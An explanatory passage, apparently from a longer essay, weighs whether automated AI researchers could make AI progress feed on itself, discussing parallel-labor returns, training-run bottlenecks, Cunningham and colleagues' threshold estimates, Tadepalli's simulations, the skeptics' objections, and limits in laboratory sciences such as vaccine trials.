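When a quarter of the schedule is fixed, the values in the first two rows are quite close. Consider a 12-month project with a three-month training run. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the labor reduces the other nine months to 0.9, so the project takes 3.9 months. Another tenfold increase in labor would save only about 19 more days, while shortening the run from three months to one would save two months. A director with millions of AI researchers should therefore assign many of them to shortening the run.

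Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, gives an example with a tighter limit for science in general. If AI makes 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole process speeds up by only about 65 percent. He admits that this is simplistic because the bottlenecks may change. The fixed quarter in the table is also invented, and in AI research it could shrink as training methods improve.

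Researchers could measure λ for AI research directly. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Because every group would start from the same point, researchers could separate duplication from ideas getting harder to find. The study with 1,024 agents was close to this design but used ordinary software. In one small test on machine-learning research, four agents did no better than one.

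### Whether progress is already feeding itself

Other researchers have asked whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for the process to continue with no extra staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

r × (gain in research effort per point) × (points gained from better software) > 1.

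They take r as 1 because both software efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They estimate that the score rises by 6.5 points whenever software becomes 2.7 times as efficient. Each further point must therefore make research about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive, after a period in which the models gained 16 points. The estimate spreads that fourfold gain over the 16 points, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably too optimistic, and a twofold gain would give only about 4 percent per point. Anthropic has also not found even a sustained doubling of its research pace, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold gain across all its research.

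The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. They are probably right that progress is not yet sustaining itself, because 9 percent is a generous estimate. But the gain per point seems to be rising, and a company could cross the threshold before outsiders had the data to notice.

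Tadepalli starts by objecting to the usual model, which treats enough weak researchers as equal to any strong one. That model implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The wartime penicillin chemists are a good reason to share this doubt. In Tadepalli's own model, AI has to improve in two ways at once. It must handle more kinds of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will hold up the rest. It must also do more work with the same chips, or the company will only spread a fixed amount of AI labor over more tasks.

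Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of improvement, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. He also ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The range of tasks grew fast enough in 85 percent of them and efficiency in 56 percent, but both did in only 49 percent. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

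Two of his assumptions make acceleration look easier than it may be. He left out experimental compute, so his model cannot account for a shortage of it. He also assumed that an AI able to do tasks of a given length can do all shorter ones, but today's agents sometimes fail tasks that take a person only hours. On the other hand, AI might choose research directions much better than any person, which could make acceleration easier, and his model includes this only as a gain in efficiency.

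### The dispute over abundance

Chan and colleagues, like Eth and Davidson, base their case on the workforce continuing to grow, so they do not need to assume that a hundred times the labor gives a hundred times the pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that at the current rate of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, an increase that took the number of American researchers seven decades. Even if λ is only 0.25, a second hundredfold increase would raise the pace from 3.2 to 10 times the original, provided ideas did not become harder to find just as quickly. A company can also use better software in its research almost at once, whereas better chips need new factories.

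Abundant AI researchers could also work on the bottlenecks. They could learn to predict large training runs from small ones, shorten the runs, and find better ways to organize themselves. Gun designers at Los Alamos did something similar when they practiced with ordinary uranium instead of waiting for uranium-235. More capable AI researchers could also contribute better methods as well as more labor. A few crystallographers settled the dispute over penicillin's structure, which hundreds of chemists could not, because they had a better method.

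Skeptics doubt that more research means more progress. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously without a matching increase in progress. They fear that AI will widen this gap if it speeds up paper production without removing the real bottlenecks. The writer Ramez Naam has pointed to Intel, where thousands of engineers used computers with Intel chips to design better ones. This feedback loop produced steady improvement rather than an explosion. Chan and colleagues accept that earlier technologies had such loops but reply that AI could eventually do nearly all the work of designing its successor, which a chip never did.

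AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that models are getting better at many tasks at once rather than becoming superhuman at a few. He expects them to become far better than people at fixing bugs and writing code, but he expects the software they work on to face much the same constraints.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress could stall after a fast start. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that one a hundred times as efficient, the total computing needed falls only by about half. Some processes are already close to their limits. If code uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. Progress might also depend on new data, which AI may be able to produce for mathematics and programming but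 not for every subject.

The two sides are partly discussing different situations. Anthropic's experience and the gap between code and releases support the skeptics where AI does only part of the work, because people have to do the rest. Chan and colleagues are mainly describing research with no people left in it, which has not yet been tried. The evidence on duplication and training runs suggests that a sudden hundredfold increase in labor would make AI research only several times as fast. Whether the pace then kept rising would depend on r and σ, and current data are consistent with values of each that imply either answer.

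### Laboratory sciences

AI research suits AI researchers unusually well because almost all of it happens on computers. An agent can change a program, run it and learn within minutes whether the change helped, while in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, gives a way to compare fields. A field's gain from AI depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If those remaining tasks are a strong enough limit, a field can have excellent AI researchers and still gain little.

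Moderna's vaccine took 342 days from the release of the virus's sequence to American authorization, including 145 days spent on a sterility test and on waiting for volunteers' bodies to respond. Suppose that half of the other 197 days went on planning, analysis and paperwork (an invented share), and that AI made this work ten times as fast. That would have saved about 89 days, making the whole project 1.35 times as fast. The saving is about three times what unlimited scientists could have achieved on the design and first batch, mainly because AI could also help the trial staff and regulators. But the trial would still have had to enroll 30,000 people and wait for results. As Chan and colleagues note, a vaccine must also be manufactured, distributed and given to people one at a time.

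Computers can sometimes replace a slow experiment. AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, predicts protein structures that crystallographers would otherwise have to work out from crystals. It could learn to do this because laboratories had already published well over 100,000 structures. When no such record exists, someone has to do the experiments first, as the physicists at Los Alamos did with plutonium-240.

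AI could also save time by choosing better experiments, even if each one takes as long as before. Suppose that a drug entering trials has a 10 percent chance of working, and that AI raises this to 20 percent by picking better candidates (the figures are invented). A company that tests one drug after another would need five trials on average to find one that works, instead of ten, which could save many years. In the COVID-19 emergency the saving would have been much smaller, because the first two vaccines to finish their large American trials both worked.
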